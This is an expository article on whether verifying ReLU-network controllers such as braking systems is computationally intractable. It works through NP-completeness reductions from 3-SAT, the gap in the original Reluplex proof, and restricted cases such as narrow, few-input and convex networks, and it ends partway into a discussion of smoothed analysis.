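# Is it computationally intractable to verify that no input makes a learned controller fail?

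## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained neural network gives no unacceptable output on any input from a stated set. It is needed most for learned controllers, which are trained networks that turn sensor readings into actions. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains that a controller is trained on a finite set of examples but then receives readings outside that set, and that even a slight change to an input can produce a wrong output. A guarantee therefore has to cover every reading the controller could receive.

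The number of possible readings grows exponentially with the number of sensor values. Theorists have also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving NP-complete problems. Whether this makes a guarantee impossible depends on the exact question.

### One braking decision

A car is approaching a stopped vehicle. Its sensors report the distance d in metres and the speed v in metres per second, and a network uses these two numbers to choose a braking command. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses a system of this kind as a benchmark, with distances from 0 to 60 and speeds from 0 to 30, and the car must stop before the distance reaches zero. In the benchmark from *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the controller predicts the braking force from an image. In both benchmarks the network acts repeatedly,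 and each action changes the next reading. Verifying a single decision is simpler but already involves most of the difficulty.

Write f for the function that the network computes, X for the set of inputs that the guarantee must cover, and U for the set of unsafe outputs. The question is then:

**Does any input x in X give an output f(x) in U?**

X and U together form the specification. A counterexample is an input in X whose output lies in U. The controller is safe relative to this specification exactly when no counterexample exists.

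A toy controller small enough to check by hand makes this concrete. Let the braking command be

b = max(0, v − d/2) − max(0, v − d/2 − 10),

which runs from 0 (no braking) to 10 (full braking). Suppose that a car doing at least 10 metres per second with at most 10 metres to go must brake with a force of at least 5. Then X contains the readings with d between 0 and 10 and v between 10 and 30, and U contains every command below 5. On X the quantity v − d/2 is smallest at the corner d = 10, v = 10, where it equals 5, so the command never drops below 5 and the controller is safe. Now stretch X to cover distances up to 12. The reading d = 12, v = 10 gives a command of 4, a counterexample.

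Testing could easily miss the unsafe readings. They fill a small triangle in one corner, 1/240 of the area of the stretched X, so a hundred readings drawn at random would all land outside it about two times in three. A passed test is evidence only about the readings tested, while verification has to determine whether any reading in X is unsafe.

Verification settles nothing beyond the specification, which somebody has to write. This was feasible for the collision-avoidance controllers that Katz and colleagues examined, because the inputs were physical quantities such as the courses and speeds of two aircraft. They proved, for example, that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Specifications for images are harder to write. Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone who could define mathematically which pictures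 show a dog would probably not need a network to recognise one.

Researchers often settle for local robustness, the property that the output stays acceptable for every input within a stated distance of one given input. For a classifier, *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines it as requiring every input in a small neighbourhood of a fixed input to receive the same label. The toy controller does not brake at d = 40, v = 10, and it still does not brake if both readings shift by up to 5. It does not brake at d = 20.5, v = 10 either, but it does if v increases by one metre per second. Local robustness is fairly weak because it covers only the inputs near one given input, and a network that gives the wrong label throughout a neighbourhood still satisfies the same-label version.

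### ReLU networks and their patterns

Most of the theory concerns ReLU networks. Each unit forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant to get a number z, and outputs max(0, z), a function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A unit is on when z is positive and off otherwise. Each layer of units feeds the next, and the last layer is usually a plain weighted sum.

The toy controller is a ReLU network with two units, A = max(0, v − d/2) and B = max(0, v − d/2 − 10). An activation pattern is the set of units that are on for a given input. The command is 0 when both units are off, v − d/2 when only A is on, and 10 when both are on. B cannot be on while A is off, so only three of the four possible patterns occur. Within each pattern the command is a linear function of the readings (counting a constant as linear), so over all inputs it consists of linear pieces joined at their edges.

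A verifier is a program that answers the verification question. It is sound if it never returns "safe" for an unsafe network, and complete if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "don't know" is sound.

The toy controller shows how a serious verifier can be sound and still incomplete. In the original X, where distances go up to 10, v − d/2 lies between 5 and 30, so A lies between 5 and 30 and B between 0 and 20. If a verifier treats A and B as independent, it computes a range of −15 to 30 for the command A − B, although the true range is 5 to 10. The method is sound because the wider range contains every command the network can give. But that range also contains unsafe commands the network never gives, so the method returns no verdict on a safe controller. Such an overestimate of the possible values is called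 a relaxation, and verifiers use relaxations because they are quick to compute.

Checking the on/off patterns one at a time removes the slack. Unit A is on for every input in X. If B is off, the command is v − d/2, which is at least 5; if B is on, the command is 10. These are the only two cases, and the command is safe in both.

The drawback is the number of cases, since a network with n ReLU units has up to 2^n patterns. Katz and colleagues note that a naive encoding splits the problem into 2^n parts in the worst case. Their collision-avoidance networks had 300 units each, and so up to about 2 × 10^90 patterns.

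Here, "sound" and "complete" apply to the network as a mathematical function on real numbers. A deployed network computes with rounded numbers, so a proof about the function does not automatically carry over to the deployed network.

### The number of inputs

Two sensors that each report one of 65,536 values allow about 4.3 billion combinations, few enough for a computer to try them all. Ten such sensors allow about 10^48.

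A controller that takes camera images has far more possible inputs. Even a small greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 pixels with 256 possible grey levels each, which makes 256^7056 possible images, or about 10^16,992. Checking only local robustness reduces the number. If each pixel may change by at most one grey level, up or down, it has up to three possible values, but that still leaves up to 3^7056 images, or about 10^3,366. A machine that tested a trillion images a second for the age of the universe would test fewer than 10^30.

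These figures rule out trying every image. They do not show that the question is hard to answer, as a linear controller makes plain. Suppose that the braking command is a constant plus a weighted sum of the pixel values,

b = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₀₅₆x₇₀₅₆,

and that each pixel may range between its own lower and upper limit. (A set of this shape is a box.) To find the largest possible command, look at one pixel at a time. If its weight is positive, set the pixel to its upper limit; if the weight is negative, set it to its lower limit. Each pixel contributes its own term to the sum, and no other pixel affects that term, so the best choice for each one separately is also the best choice for all of them together. Reversing the choices gives the smallest command, which is the one that matters if the danger is braking too little. About seven thousand elementary steps thus settle the question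 for all 10^3,366 images, or for all 10^16,992.

The same holds for linear networks with many layers, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear. Bollig shows that when every unit only computes a weighted sum, finding an unsafe input reduces to linear programming, the problem of satisfying a list of linear inequalities. Fast methods exist for this problem, and they work for any X and U that such inequalities describe, not only boxes.

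The hardness must therefore come from how the network combines its inputs. Two ReLU units are enough to make the pixel-by-pixel method fail. Let x and y range between 0 and 1, and let the output be max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x), which is the distance between x and y. Raising x increases the output when x is larger than y and decreases it when x is smaller. The right setting for x depends on y, so we can't choose it by looking at x alone. Checking the four corners is enough when there are only two inputs, but with thousands of inputs and many layers, the choices can depend on one another in complicated ways.

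Even so, having 2^300 patterns to check does not prove that the problem is hard, any more than having 10^16,992 images does. Some clever method might rule out nearly all the patterns at once, as is possible with the images in the linear case. Proving that no fast method works for every network requires a different kind of argument, which uses terms from complexity theory.

### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how the time to solve them grows with the length of the input. "Input" here means the whole problem description, so for verification it includes the network's weights and the specification as well as the number of sensor values. A method runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most a constant times some fixed power of that length. The class P contains the problems that some polynomial-time method solves. This is a worst-case standard, so the bound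 must hold for the hardest input of each length, however rare.

NP contains the problems whose yes answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT. Given a list of conditions, each on at most three true-or-false variables, can some choice of values satisfy them all? Bollig uses this instance:

(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄).

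Setting X₂ and X₃ to true satisfies all three conditions, whatever the values of the other two variables, and this is easy to check. Four variables allow only 16 combinations of values, but a hundred allow about 10^30. A proposed solution is still easy to check at that size, but no known polynomial-time method always finds one when one exists.

A reduction is a polynomial-time translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. If 3-SAT reduces to a problem Q, then we can solve 3-SAT by translating it into Q and solving Q. A fast method for Q would therefore give a fast method for 3-SAT, so Q is at least as hard as 3-SAT. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and so are thousands of other problems. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP, and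 P would equal NP.

The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Verification belongs to NP or coNP depending on how one words the question. "Does an unsafe input exist?" is in NP because a counterexample proves a "yes" answer, and running the network once on that input is enough to check it. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) makes this argument. "Is the network safe?" is in coNP because the same counterexample proves a "no" answer. For ReLU networks and linear specifications, the first question is NP-complete and the second is coNP-complete.

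Papers differ on what a positive answer means. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), it means that an unsafe input exists, while in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), it means that none does.

One bad input proves a controller unsafe, but nobody knows of a kind of short proof that exists for every safe controller. A route problem shows how much computation it can take to prove that something doesn't exist. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts how Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. Checking its length was easy. The claim that no shorter trip exists has the same form as "no unsafe input exists", and proving it took researchers until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years on a single processor. They succeeded even though the general route problem is NP-complete.

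### Three meanings of "intractable"

People who call verification intractable may mean that no polynomial-time method handles every case. This follows from NP-completeness if P and NP differ, which nobody has proved. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow says he firmly believes that they differ but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

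They may instead mean that the hardest cases need exponential time, which is a much stronger statement. For 3-SAT with n variables, many theorists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which every method needs at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε above zero. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new running time as 2^O(n log log n / √log n), which is lower than exponential but still far above any polynomial. The belief that P and NP differ is as plausible as it was before the refutation.

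Or they may mean that verifiers fail on the networks people actually build. No theorem about worst cases decides this. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use, and that P and NP could differ while existing solvers work well on the problems people care about. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is an example of this gap between theory and practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, and no computer will ever store a formula with that many.

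Katz and colleagues knew that the verification problem was NP-complete and expected poor worst-case performance. They still proved several properties of collision-avoidance networks with up to 2^300 patterns, because their program could ignore or discard many of the ReLU units during the search. Those networks had 300 units and took a handful of sensor values as input, so the result is little evidence about whether a network that reads camera images can be verified.

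## Why finding an unsafe input is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues stated the theorem in an appendix to *Reluplex* (2017). Deciding whether a ReLU network has an unsafe input is NP-complete when the network's weights are rational and linear inequalities describe both X and U. The proof must show that the problem belongs to NP and that 3-SAT reduces to it. Sälzer and Lange found a gap in each part and closed both in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). They saw no reason to doubt the theorem, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) still credits it to Katz and colleagues.

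### A short proof that a network is unsafe

Katz and colleagues relied on an unsafe input as a short proof that a network is unsafe. But an input is a list of real numbers, which can have any number of digits. Katz and colleagues did not rule out networks whose only unsafe inputs have too many digits to write down in reasonable time.

Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern as the proof instead. A pattern takes one bit per ReLU unit, so it is always short. Let z be the weighted sum that enters a unit. If the pattern has the unit on, z must be at least 0 and the output must equal z. If the pattern has it off, z must be at most 0 and the output must be 0. These constraints and the inequalities that describe X and U are all linear, so checking a pattern means solving one linear program, which takes polynomial time.

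The toy braking controller from the previous section shows what such a program looks like. Take the stretched X, with distances up to 12, and the pattern in which A is on and B is off. The command is then v − d/2, and the program asks for a reading that satisfies all of these:

- 0 ≤ d ≤ 12 and 10 ≤ v ≤ 30 (the reading is in X);
- v − d/2 ≥ 0 (A is on);
- v − d/2 − 10 ≤ 0 (B is off);
- v − d/2 < 5 (the command is unsafe).

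The reading d = 12, v = 10 satisfies the whole list, so this pattern proves the controller unsafe. If distances cannot exceed 10, no reading satisfies the whole list.

This argument also rescues the original one. The journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), uses the standard fact that if a linear program has rational coefficients and an optimal solution, it has an optimal solution whose numbers are not much longer than the program itself. Such a solution sits at a corner of the allowed region, where several inequalities hold with equality, and solving those equations produces fractions of moderate length. An unsafe network therefore always has an unsafe input short enough to write down, so the input can serve as the proof after all.

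Once the pattern is known, the rest is easy, however many sensor values there are. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the guesswork comes from the ReLU units, not the inputs, which fits the earlier finding that purely linear controllers are easy to verify.

### Turning a formula into a network

The other half of the proof shows that a fast verifier would give a fast method for solving 3-SAT. It translates any 3-SAT formula into a network that has an unsafe input exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

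Let the network have one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A literal is a variable or its negation. The literal X₁ has the value x₁, and the literal "not X₁" has the value 1 − x₁. For a condition whose three literals have the values p, q and r, a natural test is

1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r),

which equals 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 if none is. Add up the results for all m conditions, and the total is m exactly when every condition holds.

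This works only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. If every input is ½, then p + q + r is 1½ in every condition, the test gives 1 each time, and the total is m for every formula, satisfiable or not. The specification can't forbid fractional inputs, because linear inequalities that allow both 0 and 1 also allow everything in between. A correct translation therefore has to prevent fractional inputs from making an unsatisfiable formula look satisfiable.

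Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, does this with four ReLU units per condition. A condition with literal values p, q and r contributes

⅔ · [max(0, p − ½) + max(0, q − ½) + max(0, r − ½)] − max(0, (p + q + r)/3 − ⅓)

to the output, and the network's output is the sum of these contributions. Each of the first three units adds ⅓ if its literal is true. The fourth, the overflow unit, subtracts the surplus when more than one literal is true.

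| Literal values | First three units, after multiplying by ⅔ | Overflow unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ½, ½, ½ | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |

So when the inputs are all 0 or 1, a satisfied condition contributes 1/3 and an unsatisfied one contributes 0. The halfway point, which broke the simple test, now contributes less than an unsatisfied condition.

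For all the other fractional inputs, Soltanalian proves that rounding every value of at least ½ up to 1 and every smaller value down to 0 never lowers the output. Checking one condition at a time is enough to prove this.

Suppose first that the condition is false after rounding. Then all three literal values were at most ½ before rounding, so the first three units gave 0. The overflow unit can only subtract, so the contribution was at most 0 before rounding, and it is exactly 0 after rounding.

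If the condition is true after rounding, it contributes 1/3. Before rounding, the overflow unit subtracted at least (p + q + r)/3 − 1/3, so it added at most 1/3 − p/3 − q/3 − r/3 to the total. A literal with a value p of ½ or more added ⅔(p − ½) through its own unit, and subtracting p/3 leaves (p − 1)/3. A literal with a value p below ½ added nothing through its own unit, and subtracting p/3 leaves −p/3. Neither result is ever positive, so the condition contributed at most 1/3 before rounding.

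For example, the literal values 0.9, 0.2 and 0 give a contribution of about 0.23, and rounding them to 1, 0 and 0 raises it to 0.33.

The largest output over the whole box is therefore the largest output at a corner, where every input is 0 or 1:

**largest output = (m − u)/3,**

where u is the smallest number of conditions that any choice of true and false leaves unsatisfied. As a check, Soltanalian built the networks for 18 random formulas, with 72 to 188 ReLU units each, and had a general optimisation program find their largest outputs. The results agreed with this expression to within 10⁻¹⁴.

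The largest output is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable (u = 0) and at most (m − 1)/3 if it is not (u ≥ 1). If outputs above (m − ½)/3 are defined as unsafe, the network is unsafe exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The three-condition formula quoted earlier from Bollig becomes a network with 12 ReLU units and a safety threshold of 5/6. Setting X₂ and X₃ to true satisfies that formula, and the corresponding input (0, 1, 1, 0) gives an unsafe output of 1.

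The translation is quick because it writes four small units for each condition, so a polynomial-time verifier would decide 3-SAT, and therefore every problem in NP, in polynomial time. Rounding any unsafe input gives true and false values that satisfy every condition, so a verifier that also returns its counterexample would provide a solution to the formula.

### Two networks that differ in one condition

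Three variables allow eight different conditions, from (X₁ or X₂ or X₃) to (not X₁ or not X₂ or not X₃), one for each way of placing the negations. Every choice of true and false violates exactly one of them. For instance, setting all three variables to false violates (X₁ or X₂ or X₃), and setting only X₁ and X₃ to true violates (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃). A formula that requires all eight conditions is therefore unsatisfiable, and u is 1.

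The network has 3 inputs and 32 ReLU units. At each of the eight corners of the cube, seven conditions contribute 1/3 and one contributes 0, so the output is 7/3. At the centre, the output is 8 × (−1/6) = −4/3. By the rounding argument, no other point gives more than 7/3.

Suppose we replace (X₁ or X₂ or X₃) with a second copy of (not X₁ or not X₂ or not X₃). Setting all three variables to false then satisfies all eight conditions, so the output at (0, 0, 0) rises to 8/3. The output falls to 2 at (1, 1, 1), which violates both copies, and stays at 7/3 at the other six corners.

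The danger threshold for eight conditions is (8 − ½)/3 = 5/2. The first network never exceeds 7/3, so it is safe. The second reaches 8/3, so it is unsafe, although 28 of its 32 units are the same as in the first. Its unsafe inputs all lie close to the corner (0, 0, 0) and fill about 1/27,000 of the cube, so a thousand random tests would have about a 96% chance of missing them all.

Neither network is hard to verify, because each has only three inputs. The largest output must occur where three boundaries meet, each either a face of the cube or a plane on which some unit switches on or off. That leaves 8,436 combinations to try, and Soltanalian tried them all for many noisy variants of these two networks. Verification becomes hard when the formula has many variables, because translating it into a network preserves whatever makes the formula hard.

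### The gap in the original reduction

Katz and colleagues used the simple test, 1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r), and knew that fractional inputs were a problem. To exclude them, they added two ReLU units for each input x, which compute

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for a very small number ε. The specification required the result to lie between 0 and ε, and this was supposed to force x to within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange point out that x = 2ε passes as well, because both terms are then 0. In fact every x between 0 and 1 passes, so the extra units exclude nothing. With all inputs at ½, the formula with all eight conditions would count as satisfiable.

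Their repair replaces these units by

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which is the distance of x from ½, minus ½. It equals 0 only when x is 0 or 1, so requiring it to be 0 leaves only the inputs that stand for true and false. Katz and colleagues closed the same gap in a different way in a longer version of their paper in 2021, but according to Sälzer and Lange that version still gave no bound on the length of an unsafe input.

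Sälzer and Lange then showed that the problem stays NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a single output. It also stays NP-complete for networks with more layers in which every weight and added constant is one of three values: 0, some positive number and some negative number.

Their one-layer construction counts an output as unsafe only if it equals exactly half the number of variables. An engineer would more naturally set a limit that the output must not exceed. Soltanalian's construction uses such a limit and leaves a margin of 1/6 on either side of it, so the hardness does not depend on distinguishing outputs that are almost equal.

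### Proving danger and proving safety

The input (0, 0, 0) proves that one network of the pair is unsafe, and checking it takes one run of that network. The proof that the other network is safe had to cover all eight corners and include an argument for every input between them.

A safety proof can always take the activation patterns one at a time and show that each pattern's linear inequalities contradict each other. Such a contradiction always has a short proof, which multiplies some of the inequalities by suitable numbers and adds them to get an impossible inequality. For example, suppose A is on and B is off in the toy controller with distances up to 10. Subtracting half of d ≤ 10 from v ≥ 10 gives v − d/2 ≥ 5, but an unsafe command would have to be below 5. The other three patterns have equally short contradictions, and the four together prove the controller safe.

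With 300 units, a proof of this kind could need up to 2^300 contradictions. A cleverer proof might cover many patterns at once, and such a proof exists for many networks.

Some safe networks probably have no short, quickly checkable proof of safety. The reduction translates any unsatisfiable formula into a safe network, and a proof that the network is safe also proves that the formula has no solution. If every safe network had a short proof, every unsatisfiable formula would too, and NP would equal coNP, which would be a surprise. This follows from the coNP-completeness of deciding whether a network is safe, which *Iterated Narrow Networks* notes is the question that complete verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN answer.

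Most theorists expect that NP and coNP differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also settle P versus NP, since P = NP would make NP and coNP equal. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) puts his confidence that P and NP differ at 96 per cent. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it by a point in November 2026 when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a related conjecture about computing with additions and multiplications. The claim that some safe controllers have no short proof of safety therefore rests on a widespread and well-supported but unproved belief.

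The asymmetry also affects how far to trust a verifier. A counterexample confirms an "unsafe" verdict, but a user who gets a "safe" verdict has to trust the program unless it also supplies evidence that someone else can check. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) argues that safety-critical uses need such evidence, and describes a system in which every step of the verifier produces a certificate in exact fractions. A simple, separate program checks the certificates, so it can catch a false "safe" verdict caused by a bug in the verifier. A hard network can require a great many certificates, though each may be small.

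### What the theorem says about trained networks

One hard family of networks is enough to make the problem NP-complete, and the proof builds its networks from logical formulas, without any training. Soltanalian says explicitly that the result is not a claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify, nor a prediction of how long a verifier will take on networks trained on particular data. Soltanalian's main theorem, which shows that the hardness survives small random changes to the weights, also starts from a worst-case network.

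Sälzer and Lange think the result matters more in practice. They argue that real networks easily meet the requirements of their proofs, since nearly every network has positive and negative weights and at least one hidden layer. They conclude that we are unlikely to find a class of networks that is both useful and easy to verify.

They are right that networks with these features can still be hard to verify. But most networks in a class can be easy even if some are very hard, so a network isn't necessarily hard just because it has the same kinds of weights as a hard one. The difficulty of verifying a trained network depends on whether training produces complex dependencies like those in a difficult formula, and a proof about constructed networks gives no evidence either way.

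Verification is also hard in the worst case when the inputs are restricted to a fixed set X. In *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove that it is coNP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in coNP) to decide whether a network with one hidden layer and one output stays below a given limit on X. Their result holds for any X that contains a full-dimensional region, however small. This includes a small neighbourhood of a single input, so checking only local robustness is still coNP-hard.

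The theorem does not determine whether a particular controller is safe or how long a verifier will take to find out, which could be a second or more than a lifetime.

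## Which restrictions make verification easier, and which changes make it harder

The NP-completeness theorem is about the general problem, which includes all ReLU networks and all linear specifications. An engineer can choose a simpler kind of controller or accept an inexact answer. Sälzer and Lange were mostly right to doubt that any class of networks is both useful and easy to verify, but some exceptions suit real controllers.

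### Narrow networks

The width of a network is the number of units in its widest hidden layer. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that verification takes polynomial time at width 1. Each layer turns a number h into max(0, ah + b), which either never falls or never rises as h grows. A chain of such layers behaves the same way, so the output over an interval lies between its values at the two ends, and checking those two inputs is enough. If there are several sensors, the single unit in the first layer receives a weighted sum of their readings, and the range of that sum over a box is easy to find.

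The toy braking controller can be written with width 1: the first layer computes h = max(0, v − d/2), the second computes k = max(0, 10 − h), and the command is 10 − k. But a width-1 controller reduces all its readings to one score, and its command can only rise with that score or only fall with it, so it can't compute even the absolute difference between two readings.

The problem is NP-complete at width 4, even for networks with one input between 0 and 1. The usual translation from 3-SAT gives each variable its own input, but here a single number must encode the values of all the variables. Bournez and colleagues write this number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. The input 7/16 is 1/4 + 3/16, or 0.13 in base 4, which means "X₁ true, X₂ false". The input 5/16 is 0.11 in base 4, which makes both variables true.

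Binary digits would not work, because a ReLU network computes a continuous function and the first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½. In the base-4 code, the valid inputs that begin with 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and those that begin with 3 lie between ¾ and 1. The network uses the gap to climb from one digit to the other:

- lead(x) = 1 for x up to ½;
- lead(x) = 8x − 3 for x between ½ and ¾;
- lead(x) = 3 for x from ¾ upwards.

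In base 4, multiplying by 4 moves every digit one place to the left, so 4x − lead(x) is the number without its first digit. The network then puts that digit back at the end. Starting from 7/16, which is 0.13, it reads the 1, computes 4 × 7/16 − 1 = 3/4, and adds 1/16 to get 13/16, which is 0.31. The next step moves the 3 to the end and returns to 7/16.

The network makes one such pass for each condition of the formula. It sets a flag to ¾ at the start of the pass and subtracts ¾ as soon as a digit satisfies the condition. Before the next pass it divides the old flag by four, so that a trace of any earlier failure remains. For the formula (X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂), the input 7/16 violates the second condition and ends with a flag of ¾, while 5/16 satisfies both and ends with 0. Three units per layer are enough to hold the number, the flag and an intermediate result.

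Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not valid codes, so the fourth unit carries an error term to handle them. The network computes this term by removing the digits one by one and sending any number with a wrong first digit to 1, where it stays. If the network could do this perfectly, only the 2^n valid codes would end at exactly 0. It has to use a continuous approximation, which adds some false zeros, but Bournez and colleagues prove that these all lie close to shorter codes and can't make an unsatisfiable formula look satisfiable. The final output reaches 0 for some input if the formula is satisfiable and is at least ½ on the whole interval if it isn't. The complexity for widths 2 and 3 is still open when any number between 0 and 1 can be an input.

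This construction needs very precise inputs. Each variable uses two binary digits, so a 16-bit sensor could encode only eight variables, and a computer can try all 65,536 of its readings. The number of layers also grows with the number of variables times the number of conditions. Narrowness alone does not make verification easy, but the theorem does not rule out verifying a narrow controller with one ordinary sensor.

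Bournez and colleagues also point out that networks barely wider than the number of inputs can approximate any continuous function. Verification therefore becomes hard at about the width where networks become this expressive.

### Few inputs, or few units

Sälzer and Lange showed that one hidden layer is enough for NP-completeness, but their networks have many inputs. A network with few inputs has far fewer activation patterns than its number of units suggests. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off at a flat boundary in the input space. With two inputs, the boundaries are lines, and n lines divide a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. With d inputs, the number of pieces grows roughly as n^d. The two networks from the previous section each have three inputs and 32 units. That many units would allow 4.3 billion patterns, but 32 planes divide space into at most 5,489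 pieces. A verifier can list the pieces and solve a linear program for each.

Every further hidden layer can cut each piece again. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that for a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n units, listing all the pieces takes about n^(hd) steps, times a polynomial factor. This is polynomial if h and d are fixed, but the exponent can still be enormous. With five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, the bound is 50^30, or about 10^51 steps. That is far fewer than the 2^300 on/off patterns that 300 units allow in principle, but still far more steps than any computer could run.

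A better method would keep d out of the exponent of n, so that its running time was some function of d, however large, times a fixed power of the network's size. Such methods exist for some questions about networks. For example, an algorithm can decide whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives the same output for two different inputs in time (d + 1)^d multiplied by a polynomial in the network's size. When d = 5, the factor (d + 1)^d is 7,776 for a network of any size.

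Froese and colleagues give strong evidence that, even with one hidden layer, the running time of any verification method must have the number of inputs in the exponent on network size. They start from the problem of finding k points in a graph, one of each of k colours, that are all linked to one another. They translate it into a network with only k inputs, whose largest output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if such a group exists and at least 1 lower if it does not. A verification method that kept the number of inputs out of the exponent would therefore keep k out of the exponent for the graph problem, and do the equivalent for a whole class of problems called W[1], which nobody has found a way to do.

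They also conclude that listing the pieces is essentially the best possible method. That conclusion assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the new 3-SAT algorithms reported by Brunner and colleagues have since refuted. The conclusion may still be true, but the argument for it no longer holds. The translation from the graph problem does not depend on the hypothesis.

Both the depth and the number of inputs have to be fixed, because with unlimited depth, one input is enough for NP-hardness. This agrees with the result for narrow networks. Fixing the depth and keeping the number of inputs small may not limit a controller with a few physical sensors, but it rules out camera input.

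Limiting the number of ReLU units instead keeps verification tractable for any number of inputs. With k units, it requires solving at most 2^k linear programs, about a million for 20 units. Such a controller could take a camera image as input, but almost all of its processing would have to be linear.

### Convex networks

If all weights after the first hidden layer are zero or positive, the network computes a convex function, whose graph bends only upwards. Its smallest output can then be found with a linear program, in which the two inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z replace each unit's equation y = max(0, z). These inequalities allow y to be too large, but a larger y can never lower the output, so the minimum is still correct. It is therefore easy to check whether such a network, used as a braking controller, ever brakes too little.

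Deciding whether a controller ever brakes too hard remains NP-complete, as an example from Soltanalian shows. Each point of a graph has an input between 0 and 1, and each link uses two ReLU units to add the distance between its two points' inputs to the output. When only one input varies, the output is a convex function of it and is highest at one end of the range, so some maximum has every input at 0 or 1. The output there equals the number of links between the points at 0 and the points at 1. Finding the largest output therefore means dividing the graph's points into two groups with the most links between them, which is the well-known NP-hard problem Max-Cut.

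Convexity limits which commands a controller can give, because a convex command that has started to rise along some direction can't level off later. The toy controller levels off at 10, so it is not convex. An engineer could avoid this problem by training a convex network and capping its command afterwards. The cap doesn't interfere with the check for too little braking.

### Accepting an estimate

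Safety limits usually include a margin, so a good estimate of the worst output might be enough. In the translation from 3-SAT, a single unsatisfied condition lowers the largest output by only 1/3. With 600 conditions, outputs can reach 200, so a rough estimate need not detect this difference.

Estimating the largest output to within 5 per cent is also NP-hard. The proof uses a stronger version of 3-SAT, called the gap version. A random choice of true and false satisfies seven eighths of the conditions on average, and Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that doing noticeably better is NP-hard even for satisfiable formulas. In particular, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every choice violates at least a tenth of the conditions. With 600 conditions, the largest output is 200 for a satisfiable formula and at most 180 for the others. An estimate within 5 per cent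 would be at least 190 for a satisfiable formula and at most 189 for the others, so it would distinguish them. Bournez and colleagues prove a similar result for networks of width 4.

Froese and colleagues prove that estimating the maximum to within any factor is NP-hard. One proof subtracts (m − 1)/3 from the output, where m is the number of conditions, and applies one more ReLU. The new output is 0 everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable and reaches 1/3 if it is satisfiable, so an estimate within any factor would distinguish the two cases. This result is less informative than the 5 per cent one, although it sounds stronger, because it relies only on the difference between zero and a small positive number.

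The distance from a given input to the nearest counterexample, called the robustness radius, is just as hard to estimate. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, by Adrian Wurm, contains a network whose output is 0 for all real inputs if a formula is unsatisfiable, and reaches 1 at some corner of the cube if it is satisfiable. If outputs above ½ count as unsafe and the given input is the centre of the cube, then either some counterexample changes no input by more than ½, or there is none at any distance. Even a rough estimate of the radius would therefore reveal whether the formula is satisfiable. Adding one sensor value that makes the output unsafe at distance 1,000 would make the radius finite in both cases, but the two radii would still differ by a factor of at least 2,000.

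A verifier can still quickly compute a safe upper limit on the output. But unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a limit close to the true maximum for every network.

### Adding random noise to the weights

Perhaps the networks that are hard to verify depend on exact coincidences among their weights, which a trained network would not have. Smoothed analysis tests explanations of this kind. An adversary chooses the worst case, random noise slightly shifts every number in it, and the running time is averaged over the noise. Smoothed analysis explained why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice even though it is very slow in the worst case.

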